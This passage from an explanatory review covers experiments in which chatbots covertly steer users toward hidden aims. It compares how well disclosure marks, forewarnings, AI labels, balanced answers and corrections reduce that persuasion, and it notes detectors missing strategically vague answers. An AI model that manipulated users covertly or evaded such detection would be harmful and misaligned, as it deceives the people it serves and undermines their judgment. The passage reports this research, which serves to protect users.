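| Belief shift towards the hidden aim (100-point scale) | +15.3 points | +3.3 points |
| Change in confidence (100-point scale) | +11.2 points | +10.7 points |
| Average agreement that the chatbot had good intentions | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Average rating of the advice as biased (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 5.6 |

The marks reduced the belief shift by 78 percent, or about half a standard deviation. Confidence rose equally in people who saw the marks and people who did not, so the marks did not reduce the shift by making people unsure of themselves. People who did not see the marks became more certain of a view that the chatbot had shifted.

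Trust fell more than the intention to act. With the marks, participants' agreement that the chatbot had good intentions was 0.84 standard deviations lower, while their intention to follow at least some of the advice was 0.52 standard deviations lower. The researchers did not check what participants did afterwards.

Users rarely challenged the chatbot's motives openly. The researchers classified all 1,927 messages from the group with marks, and only 4.6 percent did so. About 40 percent showed no resistance, 28 percent disputed the substance of the advice, and 24 percent redirected the chatbot, for example by asking for specifics or refusing a suggestion. These figures include messages from before the notice appeared, but even if every challenge to the chatbot's motives came afterwards, such challenges would make up only about 7 percent of the later messages. People can evidently discount advice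 without arguing about why the chatbot gave it. The researchers did not classify the other group's messages, so it's unclear whether the marks changed how people replied.

The experiment shows the effect that accurate disclosure can have, because the interface displayed the tactic and incentive that the chatbot had chosen before writing each reply. An independent tool would have to infer them from the text, which the researchers' own classifier could not do reliably. The results therefore don't show how well a product could warn users now.

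A chatbot's developer might have access to its plans. But a developer with a hidden aim has little reason to reveal it, and an honest developer who found one could remove it instead of revealing it. A slant that arose in training may not appear in any plan at all. The same participants also received the notice, the tutorial, the tags and the explanations, so it is unclear how many of these are necessary. The notice alone may have produced much of the effect.

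### Warnings before the conversation

If a simple notice is enough, it could appear before the conversation starts, without a detector. Psychologists call telling people in advance that somebody will try to persuade them *forewarning*. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested forewarning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. A chatbot argued with each participant about housing policy in the first experiment and about one of 15 political questions in the second.

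Some participants first read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group read the same paragraph and also learned which way the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them.

Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent, with a margin from 37 to 60 percent. That estimate averages percentage reductions across topics. The average reduction in points was 2.1, about a quarter of the 8.4-point shift among people who had read no warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so the 48 percent estimate is less certain than its margin suggests. However, the chatbot usually argued against a participant's first answer, and people with extreme first answers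 tend to give more moderate ones later even without persuasion. If some of the 8.4-point shift arose this way, the warnings removed a larger share of the real persuasion than these figures indicate.

In the second experiment, the warning that named the chatbot's actual goal reduced the shift by 3.5 points, little more than the 3.2 points for the general warning. Each estimate had a margin of error of more than 3 points, so a moderate difference between the two warnings could easily have gone undetected. In the first experiment, participants also decided which of two housing organisations should receive 100 dollars. Orchinik and Rand combined this decision with four attitude questions, so their main result does not show whether the warning affected the donation.

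Another general warning had no detectable effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held that conflicted with the consensus among academic economists, such as the belief that the federal government must balance its budget as a household does. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could while staying truthful.

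They randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read nothing beforehand. Another read that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than final authorities. A third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political side they opposed. The fourth read the same claim about the training data, along with true information linking OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to the opposing party, and saw a photograph of him with one of its politicians.

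On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who read no warning. The notice about general bias made no clear difference. Agreement fell by 0.93 points with the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 with the longer one, which is 23 and 28 percent less than with no warning. People who read the longer warning also wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

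Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the bias before they used the slanted writing assistant and told others afterwards. Neither measure reduced the attitude shift. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Labelling a policy message as written by an AI or by a human expert did not change its effect, although most participants believed the labels.

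The following table also includes the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in which some people read the chatbot's instructions. The subjects and scales differ, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

| What people learned | Task | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message (Hedrih) | Reading a message | None detected |
| AI systems may be biased (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Conversation | None detected |
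| The assistant may mislead or is biased (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | Writing with suggestions | None detected |
| The chatbot favours the other party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Conversation | 23 to 28% |
| People can prompt models to persuade, and answers may be selective (Orchinik and Rand) | Conversation | 46% |
| The chatbot's actual instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Conversation | About 50% |
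| The tactic and incentive in each reply (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*) | Conversation | 78% |

In the conversations, a warning's subject seems to have mattered more than whether it referred to the particular chatbot. The warnings that worked gave people a reason to think that the answers served an aim or leaned a particular way. People who know only that a chatbot makes mistakes will look for mistakes, and a selection of true facts contains none. If they suspect that the chatbot selects its facts, they can give those facts less weight, like the informed reader in the earlier arithmetic.

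The writing experiments are harder to explain, partly because accounts of the warnings differ. Science News compares one warning to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American that the team told people the AI was going to be biased, or had been. The warnings' failure fits the pattern in the conversations if they were mainly about mistakes. If they clearly described a bias, the task probably explains the different result.

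Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* attributes the shift in users' attitudes to the fact that they in effect wrote the slanted views themselves. The suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments that people only read. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, most participants completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Plausibly, people who regard an argument as their own have little reason to discount it because of a warning about the assistant. Testing this explanation would require giving the same warning to people who write with an assistant and people who talk to a chatbot.

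### Remedies in the answer itself

Warnings leave the slanted answer unchanged and depend on users to correct for it. A balanced answer includes the missing considerations, so users don't have to notice the slant. Balanced answers need not make a chatbot less popular. In the test by Łajewska and colleagues, workers were more satisfied with answers that covered several viewpoints, and their ratings of satisfaction and balance correlated strongly (0.79). Some of that correlation may arise because people call an answer balanced when they like it, but satisfaction also changed when the researchers varied the viewpoints.

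Developers cannot rely on users to ask for the other side. In the DISARM experiment, people who could see the marks asked for a balanced or alternative perspective in only 5.5 percent of their messages. Chatbots therefore have to give balanced answers by default, at least on questions where equal treatment is the right standard.

Source links help users check whether a statement is true, but they are less useful against one-sidedness, because a one-sided answer can have a good source for every statement. Sharma and colleagues' agreeing chatbot, for example, used a collection with no opposing documents, so its links could not have shown users the other side. Many users may not check links anyway. Łajewska and colleagues found that workers were no less confident in an answer when its source was missing or did not support it, and participants in the DISARM experiment asked for evidence or tried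 to verify a claim in only 1.1 percent of messages. Links to the best opposing sources would be more helpful, because users who followed them would find what the answer had left out.

Corrections after the conversation have had mixed results. In the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, a second chatbot rebutted the false claims and more than reversed the change in belief. In another experiment, telling people afterwards that the writing assistant was biased did not reverse its effect. This may be because the rebuttal gave people arguments against the false claims, while the warning apparently gave them only a reason to distrust the source. However, the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

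The DISARM experiment provides some evidence that early disclosure is better than late disclosure. At the end, the researchers told all participants about the chatbot's hidden incentive and asked them to rate its advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, but people who had only just learned about the manipulation rated the advice as better and less biased, and were more willing to act on it, than people who had seen the marks during the conversation. The researchers did not measure beliefs again afterwards, so it is unknown how much of the 15-point shift the late disclosure reversed.

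### Distrust and false reassurance

A warning that makes people resist a manipulative chatbot may also make them resist an honest one. The clearest evidence comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, in which a chatbot instructed to stay truthful tried to correct common mistaken beliefs about economics. Without a warning, 34.4 percent of participants fully abandoned the mistaken belief, compared with 22.1 percent of those who had read the longer partisan warning.

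The researchers told Democrats that ChatGPT leaned right and Republicans that the same model leaned left, and found no reliable difference between the warnings' effects. A warning of political bias can therefore be effective whether or not it is accurate. Politicians already make such claims. Donald Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke", and prominent Democrats have argued that it reproduces biases against social groups. A party that disliked what chatbots said about its policies could reduce their influence on its own supporters by accusing the chatbots of bias, even if the answers were correct.

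Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example had picked its three favourable considerations at random. A reader who suspected it of searching for favourable ones would be 54 percent sure that the policy is good, when 77 percent was justified. The scepticism that protects people from a selective chatbot would make them disregard most of what an honest one had told them.

No one knows how often this would happen after a well-designed warning. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning reduced trust in generative AI by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. That is encouraging, but all their participants talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, so the experiments could not show whether the warning also made people discount impartial answers. The DISARM experiment had no honest chatbot either. Trust in AI assistants generally fell in both groups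 by the end, after participants had learned about the manipulation. Beyond that, the marks clearly affected only whether participants believed that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind.

If the detector is unreliable, users might also take an unmarked reply as safe when the detector had merely missed the manipulation. In the test by Srivastav and colleagues, for example, GPT-4.1 missed nearly all the strategically vague answers when it had no category to look for, so the absence of a mark would be almost no evidence that an answer was not deliberately vague. Frequent false alarms could lead users to ignore correct marks.

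Accurate marks can also falsely reassure people. The DISARM researchers worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that alerts people to manipulation but makes them think it is safe to keep talking. They suggest that in serious cases the interface should instead help people leave, by starting a new conversation, switching to another chatbot or consulting a source other than AI. Their experiment could not measure how many people would leave, because everyone had to send at least seven messages.
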